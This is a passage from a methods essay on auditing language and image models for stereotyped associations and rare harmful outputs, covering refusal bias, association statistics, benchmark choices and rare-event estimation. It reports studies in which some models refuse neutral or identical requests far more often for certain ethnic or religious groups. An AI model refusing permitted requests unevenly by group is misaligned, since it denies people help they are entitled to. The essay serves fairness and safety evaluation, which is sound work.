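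The correction is also of little use for rare concepts. Suppose people check 1,000 stories without evictions and find that the extractor wrongly labelled ten as containing one. The true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range much wider than the difference the auditor wants to measure.

### Refusals and missing labels

Models may refuse requests about some groups more often than others. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models neutral questions about pictures of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% for any group.

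Counting refusals as ordinary outputs can create a difference between groups even when the answers don't differ. If a concept appeared in 20% of Phi-3.5-Vision's answers about both Asian and Middle Eastern people, it would appear in 7.1% of all responses about Asian people and 10.2% of those about Middle Eastern people, a ratio of 1.44, because the model refused more often for Asian people. Excluding refusals would avoid this, but the remaining answers may come from easier questions for one group than for the other. The auditor should report each group's refusal rate and compare answers to prompts that the model answered for both.

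The words in refusals can also enter the counts. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same 800 requests for harmful text about each of 41 groups. Among religions, refusal rates were highest for Jews and Muslims and lowest for Taoists. Refusal length also varied by group, and some models complied but added a disclaimer about stereotypes. An extractor could mistake the words of a disclaimer for the model's associations with the group.

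Extractors can also leave some texts unlabelled. Suppose that, in 1,000 stories about nurses, the extractor identifies 300 women and 100 men and can't determine the gender of the other 600. The identified women make up 75% of the labelled nurses but only 30% of all nurses. If every unlabelled nurse were a woman, women would make up 90% of the total. Lum and colleagues left out texts without gendered pronouns, which is reasonable for measuring the balance between men and women but can hide how often a model leaves gender unspecified.

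Giving a model the option to abstain raises a similar problem. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "prefer not to answer", Qwen3.5-27B chose it in 84% of comparisons about who had made a toxic statement. Its remaining answers favoured one gender more strongly than before, with the gap rising from 0.45 to 0.63. On another test, BBQ, the gap shrank for nine of the ten main models. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high abstention rate whether the other answers are balanced.

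### Length and repeated prompt words

Longer outputs are more likely to mention any given concept. If each sentence has a 2% chance of mentioning debt, a story of ten sentences will mention it 18% of the time and a story of fifteen sentences 26% of the time. A model that writes longer stories about A would therefore seem to link A with debt, and with almost everything else. Auditors can compare average lengths before they count anything. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varied the names on otherwise identical résumés. Average sentence length in the summaries differed by less than 0.71 tokens between groups, which was statistically significant but far too small to matter.

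If the stories differ in length, the auditor can count concepts per thousand words or compare only the first hundred words of each story. The second method may miss mentions of debt that come up only near the end.

Finally, some concepts just repeat the prompt. If the auditor asks for a story about an immigrant, nearly every story will contain "immigrant", and the word will have nearly the highest possible lift. The same applies to "wheelchair user" and "wheelchair", or "low income" and "poor". These links show that the model followed the instruction. Because their tools handled partial sentences badly, Akyürek and colleagues rated the prompt and the completion together, so the prompt's own words contributed to the scores.

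Removing the exact words of the prompt from the list is easy, but removing synonyms requires judgement. The auditor can show people the prompt without the scores, ask which concepts it already implies, and list those separately. For example, "poor" would count as a finding for immigrants but not for people with a low income.

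## When does a strong link count as a stereotype?

A high score with plenty of evidence behind it shows that a model writes about two groups differently. Whether the difference is a stereotype depends on what the auditor compares the model with. Auditors use four main standards: equal rates for every group, rates in the real world, lists of known stereotypes, and people's judgement of harm. The same link often counts as a stereotype by one standard but not by another.

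### Equal rates and real-world rates

In the invented audit, 30% of the stories about group A feature poverty. Suppose a population survey found that 25% of group A and 12% of everyone else are poor.

| | Group A | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor in the stories | 30% | 18.9% | 11.1 points |
| Poor in the population | 25% | 12% | 13 points |
| Excess in the stories | 5 points | 6.9 points | |

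Measured against equal rates, the model is biased by 11.1 points. Measured against real-world rates, it exaggerates A's poverty by 5 points. But it exaggerates other people's poverty even more, so the gap between the groups is smaller in the stories than in the population. If a model exaggerates hardship for every group, an auditor who compares each group only with its own real-world rate will conclude that the model stereotypes all of them.

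Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, make the case for real-world rates and add that a stereotype has a direction. If an image generator draws mostly female doctors, it is biased, but it isn't repeating the stereotype that doctors are men. Their score therefore counts only an excess of the stereotyped attribute:

Stereotype score = the larger of 0 and (rate in the images − rate in the real world)

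They generated 2,000 pictures of people of each nationality with each of three image models. They argue that equal rates can't define a stereotype because an "unbiased" model would then have to put turbans on half of all Iranians, although only 0.2% of Iranians wear one. This is a fair objection to requiring an even split between turban and no turban. Equal rates across groups would instead require turbans to appear as often on Iranians as on Mexicans, though that makes little sense for clothing either.

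Their objection to ratio scores is weaker. They criticise an earlier measure for ignoring direction. That measure divides an attribute's rate in one group by its rate in the general population, so it does show direction, with a ratio above 1 meaning a surplus and below 1 a shortage. But it lacks a real-world rate to compare the ratio with.

The choice between subtracting and dividing matters here too. These are the results for pictures of an "Iranian person" by FLUX.1, the newest of the three models:

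| Attribute | Real-world rate used | Rate in the images | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 34% | 83.5% | 49.5 points | 2.5 |
| Turban | 0.2% | 38.2% | 38.0 points | 191 |
| Man | 50% | 83.6% | 33.6 points | 1.7 |
| Old | 40% | 66.5% | 26.5 points | 1.7 |
| Traditional clothes | 50% | 56.1% | 6.1 points | 1.1 |

The stereotype score puts beards first, while the ratio puts turbans far ahead of everything else.

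The hardest part of using this yardstick is finding the real-world rates. Dehdashtian and colleagues use 50% for several attributes, including the share of Mexicans who wear sombreros, which looks more like a placeholder than a measurement. FLUX.1 drew sombreros in 58.6% of its pictures of Mexicans, so its score is only 8.6 points. Another model, SDv3, drew them in 17.6% and scored zero. With a real-world rate of 1%, the scores would be 57.6 and 16.6. Many traits that auditors look for, such as being "lively" or "resilient", have no real-world rate.

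### Known stereotypes

An auditor needs a source for the direction of a stereotype. Dehdashtian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for attributes that people might stereotypically associate with each nationality, then measured those attributes. A list like this keeps the auditor from treating every difference as a stereotype, but it can't reveal a stereotype that isn't on it. It can also mislead, as Cheng and colleagues found with their fixed list.

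An auditor can instead use the counts to find the links first, then ask people about them. Le Jeune and colleagues did this with the roughly 650,000 stories in *StereoTales*.

### From stories to 1,580 associations

Le Jeune and colleagues tested the links in two stages. In the first, they used Fisher's exact test to check whether two whole attributes, such as religion and professional field, were related at all. They estimated the probability from randomly generated tables because there are too many possible tables to list, and they corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

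They also required a minimum Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two attributes are related:

Minimum V = 0.3 ÷ √(k − 1)

Here k is the number of values in whichever attribute has fewer. The minimum is 0.21 for gender (three values) paired with professional field (eleven values), and 0.13 for religion (six values) paired with professional field.

The usual V is too high in small samples, so they used a version that subtracts the amount expected by chance. One model's stories in one language include only 216 with a religion set by the prompt. With a sample that small, the uncorrected V would be around 0.22, well above the minimum, even if religion and profession were unrelated.

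The second stage tested individual pairs of values, such as "Jewish" and "business, finance and legal", for a surplus. It used a one-sided Fisher test with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg but valid however the tests depend on each other. Pairs also needed a lift of at least 2. The test detects only surpluses, so it can't detect stereotypes of omission, such as when a model never makes women engineers.

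The researchers ran the whole procedure once with all languages pooled, which gave 784 associations, and once for each language, which gave 1,469. Many appeared in both sets, leaving 1,580 different associations.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Each of the 247 raters in the United Kingdom judged 50 associations, and about eight people rated each association. They read a statement that one value occurs more often with another, not the stories. They said how much they agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and whether they thought the pattern was common in real-world data.

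Raters often considered an association both harmful and realistic. Of the 50 associations with the highest average harm ratings, they thought 26 were common in the real world and 18 were not. They had no majority view, or didn't know, for the other six. They considered the link between non-binary people and the arts harmful and realistic, and the link between Jewish people and finance harmful but unrealistic. The study didn't collect real-world rates, so it can't show whether the models exaggerated the associations raters considered realistic.

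Eight ratings are too few to score an individual association reliably. Ratings of the same association typically had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, so an average of eight has a standard error of about 0.35. Judging by the published spread of these averages, rater noise could account for more than a third of the variation between associations. This may explain some odd results. The link between living in a city and having no children scored 4.29, among the most harmful, while the link between children and homelessness scored 1.57.

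Le Jeune and colleagues call their count of harmful associations conservative, partly because British raters may not recognise stereotypes that are familiar elsewhere. But noise probably inflates the count. About 85% of associations fall below the threshold for harm, so random errors are likely to push more associations above it than below it.

The researchers also had all 23 models rate the associations. The models' average ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.64, which is good agreement given how noisy the human ratings are. But the models rated associations involving age, religion, income, education and immigration as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. An auditor who replaced the human raters with models would therefore find a different set of harmful stereotypes.

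### Do all models produce harmful stereotypes?

Every model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations and about 200 others. All 23 models linked low income with basic education and non-binary people with the arts. Chance could hardly produce the same links in so many models, so the study's best-supported claim is that no model is free of harmful links.

In these results, the number of models showing a link depends on the direction measured. The main text reports that 12 models linked Jewish characters to financial professions. According to the appendix, 12 models made financial professionals Jewish more often than expected, while nine gave Jewish characters financial jobs more often than expected.

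Comparisons between models are less certain. Larger models had about as many harmful associations as smaller ones. Models that people prefer in a public ranking had slightly more, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Le Jeune and colleagues take this as a sign that greater capability doesn't reduce stereotyping. But a more capable model may also include more of the personal details the prompt requests, which leaves fewer attributes unknown and gives the tests more data.

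The same study tried two prompt changes to reduce the links. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" made no measurable difference. Telling models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations found in at least two models from 393 to 327. Harmful ones fell from 94 to 81, but this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### What the lift filter excludes

The minimum lift of 2 rules out any value found in more than half of the stories. In the English stories, 84% of Christian characters live in cities and 74% rent their homes. If the figures are similar for everyone else, no link between a group and city life or renting could pass the filter, however strong it was.

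The filter is also almost impossible to pass when the prompts split the stories equally between two values, such as urban and rural. Yet the published list links living in a city to being aged 30 to 44 for 21 of the 23 models. To pass the filter as described, those models would have had to write almost no rural characters in that age range. The list therefore probably includes links that passed without the lift requirement, which the researchers dropped for part of their analysis of languages.

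### Are the stereotypes specific to a language?

About half of a model's harmful links appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models adopt the stereotypes of the culture that the prompt language evokes. But each attribute value has only 36 stories per model and language, so a link that exists in every language could easily be statistically significant in only a few.

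Suppose that, in every language, a model gives low incomes to 20% of the characters of one religion and 8% of those of the other five. The lift is exactly 2. In each language, the auditor would expect about 7 low-income characters among the 36 stories about that religion, and about 14 among the other 180. The chance of detecting the link depends heavily on the correction for multiple tests:

| Significance cut-off | Chance of detection in one language | Average number of languages out of ten |
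|---|---|---|
| 5%, no correction | 54% | 5.4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 18 pairs tested, no other link | 10% | 1.0 |

Even if the model behaved identically in all ten languages, about 90% of the links found in any of them would appear in only one or two after correction. Without correction, only about 3% would. The appendix on languages gives the cut-off as p < 0.05 but doesn't specify whether that is before or after correction.

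Both figures also assume that the pair of attributes passed the first stage. If this were the only link between religion and income, Cramér's V would be about 0.11, below the minimum of 0.21, so the first stage would usually remove the pair before anyone tested the link.

Low power could also explain why harmful links looked more local than benign ones. Many benign links, such as the one between seniors and retirement, are so strong that 36 stories are enough to find them in any language. If harmful links tend to be weaker, they will be significant in fewer languages.

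The paper's robustness checks don't address the small number of stories. One shows that all 23 models have a similar distribution of harmful links across languages, so a few unusual models can't be responsible for it. But every model has the same 36 stories per value, so low power would affect them all in the same way. Another check supports a cluster of French, Italian and Dutch by resampling the list of associations, but it doesn't resample the stories, so it leaves out the noise from having so few of them.

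In a third check, which pools the models, 21.6% of associations are concentrated in one or two languages, and 15.3% are spread almost evenly across nine or ten. This check is more relevant because a moderate link that several models share should turn up in many languages when the models are pooled. It is less informative about links detected only two or three times in total, since they can't be spread across ten languages.

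The best evidence for cultural differences comes from the researchers' advance predictions that harmful links about minority groups would be more common in the languages where those groups are minorities. In nearly all of the 23 models, for example, English stories had more harmful links about Latin Americans than stories in other languages did. Low statistical power alone wouldn't produce this pattern if power were equal in every language.

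However, statistical power varies with how often a group appears. Latin Americans make up 37% of the characters with a known origin in English stories and 2% in Hindi ones, so a test can hardly detect a link between Latin Americans and low income in Hindi. Seven of the predicted increases were significant, and six of these concern people from a particular region. In all six, the language is among the three in which characters from that region are most common. Models may therefore write about these groups more often in those languages without portraying them more harshly.

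Combining the published stories from all 23 models gives 828 stories per value and language, enough to detect the link in the example almost every time. An auditor could then test directly whether the ratio of rates differs between languages, instead of counting the languages in which it is significant.

### What the prompt and the extractor add

The prompt called for many details about the main character's background and listed 13 kinds, including sexual orientation, religion, political views and immigration status. Few people who ask for a 200-word story about changing a spark plug would expect to learn the character's sexual orientation. The study therefore measures which identity a model chooses when encouraged to mention one, much as *BiasDora* measured which word a model chooses for a given letter. The links may be real, but readers would probably encounter them less often in ordinary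 stories.

To check the extractor, the researchers labelled 30 English and French stories themselves. On average across attributes, the extractor contradicted their labels in 4.8% of cases and returned "unknown" in another 8.7% where they had found a value, but the results varied widely between attributes. For professional field, which is involved in many of the harmful associations, the extractor contradicted their labels in 4 of the 30 stories. With so few stories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

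Thirty stories are also too few to show whether the errors are more common for some groups than for others. The audit has 79 attribute values, so most of them were not the subject of any checked story. The other eight languages had no such check.

Some links also follow from the extraction rules. The extractor could assume that a child has no children, so a link between being a child and being childless appeared in the results for all 23 models.

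### Lists of the top PMI words

Other studies skip most of these steps and interpret a list of the words with the highest PMI for each group. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models rewrite part of a dataset of sentence pairs. For each photo caption, a model wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. They then listed the ten words with the highest PMI for each of "man", "men", "woman" and "women", requiring only that a word occur with the group term three times.

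GPT-4's words for "woman" included "oven", "baking" and "heels", and its words for "men" included "football", "gym" and "skyscraper". Proebsting and Poliak conclude that the models associate men with violence, work and physical activity, and women with domestic life, leisure and appearance.

They also marked which words passed a likelihood ratio test, and the marks support only part of this conclusion. Of the 120 words listed for the three models, 64 were significant at the 1% level, with 26 of 40 for GPT-4 but only 14 of 40 for Mistral. For GPT-4, "baking" and "oven" passed for "woman", while "spiderman" and "hamburger" did not pass for "man". In the original human-written dataset, none of the ten words for "man" passed, including "burns" and "tractor". The test didn't correct for searching the whole vocabulary, so some of the marked words could also be due to chance.

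The unmarked words are equally poor evidence against a stereotype. The researchers note as an exception that two of the models linked "woman" with "scientist" in one kind of sentence, but neither link was significant. For race, the top words were mostly uninformative, such as "is" and "the". The models seldom mentioned race, so these results are weak evidence of how they would portray different races if they did.

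In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) used word lists in a different way. They asked eight vision-language models, which take pictures and respond in text, to describe 18,360 artificial pictures of people at work. The pictures came in matched sets meant to differ only in gender, race or colour. The researchers scored each description for warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, and used PMI to find words that illustrated the results.

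For each gender, race and colour, they took the 20 words with the highest PMI among those related to warmth or competence, and looked for words that several models shared. They don't mention a minimum count. Without one, a word that appears once, in a description of a man, could tie for the highest PMI with a word that appears in hundreds of descriptions of men and none of women. Looking for shared words helps, because the same accident is unlikely to occur in most of the models. But all the models were given the same pictures, so a quirk of the image generator could affect all their descriptions.

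The word lists also fit the conclusions poorly. Descriptions of men scored lower on competence than descriptions of women, and Choi and colleagues support this by citing "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual" for men and "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty" for women. Most readers would draw the opposite conclusion from those words. The researchers also cite "smooth", "plain" and "neutral" as evidence that the models describe people in white-toned pictures as warmer than those in red-toned ones, but these words could just as well describe the clothes or the background.

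The scores are better evidence than the words because they compare matched pictures. But with 9,180 pairs of men and women, even very small differences are statistically significant. The gap in competence was about 0.37 standard deviations of the paired differences for the smaller Llama model and 0.05 for the larger Qwen model, and both were significant at the 0.1% level.

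## Do the same statistics work for rare but dangerous links?

A stereotype usually does harm by recurring in many outputs. Other content, such as working instructions for a weapon or a sexual image of a child, can do serious harm in a single output. An auditor looking for such content needs to know how often the model produces it, as well as whether it does so more often for one group.

### Ratios and absolute rates

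Suppose people use the model from the invented audit to write 100 million stories, a tenth of them about group A. One story in a million contains weapon instructions, and one in a hundred contains an insult aimed at the main character.

| | Weapon instructions | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Stories containing it | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected with A | 10 | 100,000 |
| Observed with A | 100 | 110,000 |
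| Lift | 10 | 1.1 |
| G² | 461 | 1,091 |
| Delta P | 0.00001 | 0.0011 |

Lift ranks the instructions first, while G² and Delta P rank the insults first. None of these scores accounts for severity. Insults appear in 10,000 times as many stories, so they do more harm in total unless one set of instructions is worse than 10,000 insults. Many people would say it is, but the auditor has to make that judgement.

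Lift is still useful for choosing a remedy. If a developer reduced the rates in stories about A to the rates in other stories, every set of instructions would disappear, but only about 11,000 of the million insults would. To remove the rest, the developer would have to make the model less insulting to everyone.

The original audit of 10,000 stories would probably have missed both links. It had a 1% chance of including any weapon instructions. With the same mix of groups, the auditor would need about 3 million stories for an 80% chance of finding two sets of instructions, the minimum for a significant surplus. For an 80% chance of detecting the surplus of insults, the auditor would need about 700,000 stories.

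Rates this low matter because people use these models so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of answering a query harmfully would give one harmful answer a day, on average, if it received a million queries a day. About 37% of days would have none, so a day without a harmful answer would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

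### What Concept2Concept found

The image audits by Abdel Magid and colleagues provide a test of how much association scores contribute to finding dangerous content. Their method, Concept2Concept, counts the concepts and pairs of concepts that an object detector finds in generated images. Because the number of pairs can be enormous, they suggest narrowing the list with lift and two other scores from data mining:

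Support = outputs with both concepts ÷ all outputs

Confidence = outputs with both concepts ÷ outputs with the first

For group A and "poor", support is 3% and confidence is 30%. Support is an absolute rate, so it shows the difference in scale that lift does not. Support is 0.11% for A and insults, but one in a million for A and weapon instructions. However, data miners often discard pairs below a minimum support, and almost any minimum would remove the pair with weapon instructions.

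Concept2Concept also measures how much a concept depends on the prompt, by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency across prompts by its overall frequency. A concept that appears in 10% of the images for every prompt scores 0, while one that appears in every image for one prompt out of ten, and in no others, scores 3. This could help an auditor find the few prompts that trigger something dangerous. But with one image per prompt, any concept found in one image out of a thousand would score about 32, even if it appeared at random. The method therefore sets a minimum frequency, which can remove rare dangerous concepts too.

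The most serious discovery came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts, generated images and users' preferences between images. Developers used it to train PickScore, a program that scores the output of image generators and helps to improve them. Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 rows, kept the preferred image from each row, and listed the concepts that appeared with "girl" and with "woman".

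Both lists included words for nudity. When Abdel Magid and colleagues examined the images and traced them to their prompts, they found child sexual abuse material and pornography. Some prompts in the dataset explicitly requested such material, but others that led to sexual images were as neutral as "An asian woman". The dataset's creators had filtered it with a list of forbidden keywords, but such a filter misses any image whose prompt contains none of those keywords. The creators took the dataset offline after Abdel Magid and colleagues reported the rows.

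This discovery required a list of concepts that appeared together and someone to inspect the images. An association score was unnecessary and could have hidden the problem. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 images contained a girl, 400 contained nudity, mostly of adults, and ten contained both. If the two were independent, about 20 images would contain both, so the lift would be 0.5. The pair would then be near the bottom of a list ranked by lift, among the apparent shortages, even though the ten images would be just as serious.

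Inspection mattered because an object detector can't reliably tell a girl from a young woman. Finding nothing in 10,000 images would also have been weak evidence that the link was absent, since the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 300 per million. The detector's vocabulary also limits the search. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared five detectors and found that one with a fixed list of everyday objects was of no use for a broad search.

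Unusual combinations were more helpful in their audit of a synthetic version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures for training image classifiers. An image generator made 100 pictures for each label. "Dreadlocks" appeared with "beanie", "mask" and "ski", which led the researchers to several labels with the wrong pictures. "Redbone", a breed of dog, had pictures of people, and "turnstile" had pictures of a band with that name. The pictures for "ski" showed people with certain skin tones and hairstyles instead of skis. A score that compares O with E could help rank such surprising pairs near the top. For these errors, an auditor could also check how often the detector found the object named in the prompt.

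Other findings needed only frequencies. Nearly all the images for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. Lift would have added little, because its value depends on how many prompts in the set were about other conditions.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also repeated two earlier audits of gender in pictures of people at work. They found women in 28.4% of the pictures when repeating *Stable Bias*, close to the original 31.1%, but in 19.6% when repeating *Try Before You Bias*, which had reported 31.6%. They believe the second gap arose because many images contained no detectable person. Their extractor was a model that answered the question "What is this person's gender?", and the reported shares of men and women add up to 100%. If it answered "man" whenever nobody was visible, about 38% of the pictures would have to show nobody to explain the whole gap. *Try Before You Bias* also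 included many prompts that weren't about jobs, so the two figures weren't fully comparable.

In both replications, women made up well under 47%, their share of the US workforce. Showing this requires a frequency and a benchmark, but no association score.

### Blood in one picture out of four

A high frequency can be alarming without showing what caused it. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) gave seven image generators the same prompts in 14 languages. Each prompt asked for a person, a man or a woman from one of 171 cultures, using one of three wordings, for a total of 1,539 prompts per language. Another model then described each image. For the image generator Kandinsky 2.1, more than 24.7% of the descriptions for prompts in Chinese (at least 380 images) contained the word "blood".

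The possible link is between blood and prompts written in Chinese, rather than Chinese people. Only nine of these 1,539 prompts asked for a Chinese person, and the others asked for people from 170 other cultures.

To test even that link, an auditor needs to know how often "blood" appears when the same prompts are in other languages. Chinese prompts would produce blood about 25 times as often as English prompts if the English rate were 1%, but only 1.2 times as often if it were 20%, in which case the model would produce a lot of blood in either language. The main results don't include the English rate.

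Holtermann and colleagues did compare languages when they selected the words. They used the log-odds method with a Dirichlet prior to find words that were more common for one language than for the others combined, and kept the ten with the highest significant z-scores. These scores are evidence of a difference, but the difference could be small. With this many images, 24.7% would be significantly higher than 22% in a simple test.

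The choice of comparison group also affects the explanation. The researchers saw similar images of scars and blood for Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts. They list only English and Russian as languages that Kandinsky 2.1 supports, so it may produce these images for any language it handles poorly. A later version, Kandinsky 3, often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for six languages, and the researchers suggest that unfamiliarity with those languages was the cause. Comparing Chinese with both supported and unsupported languages would help show whether the images are specific to Chinese or common among unsupported languages.

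The frequency is also less certain than it would be with 1,539 independent images. The researchers generated one image for each of the nearly identical prompts, all with the same random seed, which sets the starting noise. A quirk of that seed could have affected many of the images, so the auditor should repeat the test with other seeds.

The result is still unacceptable. A product that shows blood a quarter of the time when users ask for a picture of a person is faulty, however often English prompts produce blood. The absolute rate is enough to establish the fault, but the auditor needs a comparison to say what the blood is associated with.

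### Estimating rates without waiting for the behaviour

When a behaviour is very rare, an auditor's sample may contain no occurrences to count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that the average of a small sample is then almost always zero, whether the true rate is one in ten billion or far lower. Researchers have developed several ways to get a better estimate with the same amount of compute.

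One is to extrapolate from prompts that come close to producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test prompt leads to the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. For each probability p, they calculate:

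Score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. Extending the line gives about one in 180 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and one in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method fits a line to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which may not be true if people deliberately look for weaknesses.

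An estimate within a factor of ten of the true value is often accurate enough to decide whether a risk needs attention, but it is too imprecise for an association score. If the estimates for two groups could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100. An auditor couldn't use those estimates to establish a lift of 10 unless the two groups shared most of the error.

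Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the behaviour more common on purpose and then correct for it. If the altered procedure makes a case 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Wu and Hilton tried this on very small language models, searching for inputs that would make the model produce a chosen word, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

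The follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, shows that importance sampling can return zero if the search finds no input that triggers the behaviour, while extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates mattered much more, the method that overestimated could do better. An auditor should therefore decide which error would be worse before choosing a method.

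*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies biased sampling to whole texts. The researchers used a small model that writes children's stories and looked for stories with an unusually high reading age. Their procedure repeatedly cuts a story short, generates a new ending, and favours endings that raise the reading age. By combining and reweighting the results, they estimated the probability of stories far rarer than any among 4.2 million ordinary samples, while generating about the same amount of text. Some estimates for the most extreme stories changed substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the procedure, so estimates in that range are probably reliable only to the nearest factor of ten.

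Someone also has to read the rare stories, because many with the highest reading ages were not advanced prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than fifty times. The method needs a score that rises gradually, so for a concept that is simply present or absent, the auditor would have to find a related measure that rises as a story gets closer to it.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often five small open models give harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that testing only one answer per request can make a model look safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they answered once. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

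Extractor errors can inflate such figures. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. This study's classifier was probably more accurate, because it flagged at least one answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of requests.

Importance sampling can itself also be dangerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that the method deliberately causes many failures during testing. This matters most for AI systems that can take actions, since a severe failure could do real damage.

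### Choosing which outputs to label

If the auditor already has a large collection of outputs, labelling them may be the main expense. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Items with a higher automatic risk score are more likely to be sampled, and each labelled item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. Because every item has some chance of selection, the estimate doesn't depend on the risk score being right. In a simulation, this method gave narrower confidence intervals from the same number of labels, with negligible bias.

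Suppose an auditor has a million stories, and a risk score marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. The auditor labels 2,000 of the suspicious stories and 2,000 of the others, and finds a dangerous concept in 40 of the first set and none of the second. Each suspicious story in the sample represents five, so the auditor estimates that 200 of the million stories, or 0.02%, contain the concept. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 stories would have had a 45% chance of containing no cases.

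The estimate is still uncertain because the auditor checked only 2,000 of the 990,000 stories that the risk score didn't mark. Finding no cases in that sample is compatible with a rate of 0.15%, which would mean almost 1,500 more cases among the 990,000. A single case in the sample would have represented 495 stories and more than tripled the estimate.

The same sample can give a separate rate for each group, and the weights correct for a risk score that marks stories about A more often. The auditor can calculate lift or Delta P from the weighted counts, but shouldn't enter them into G² or Fisher's test, because either test would treat one labelled story as 495 independent ones. A bootstrap that resamples the labelled stories with their weights avoids this, although it can't account for cases that the sample missed.
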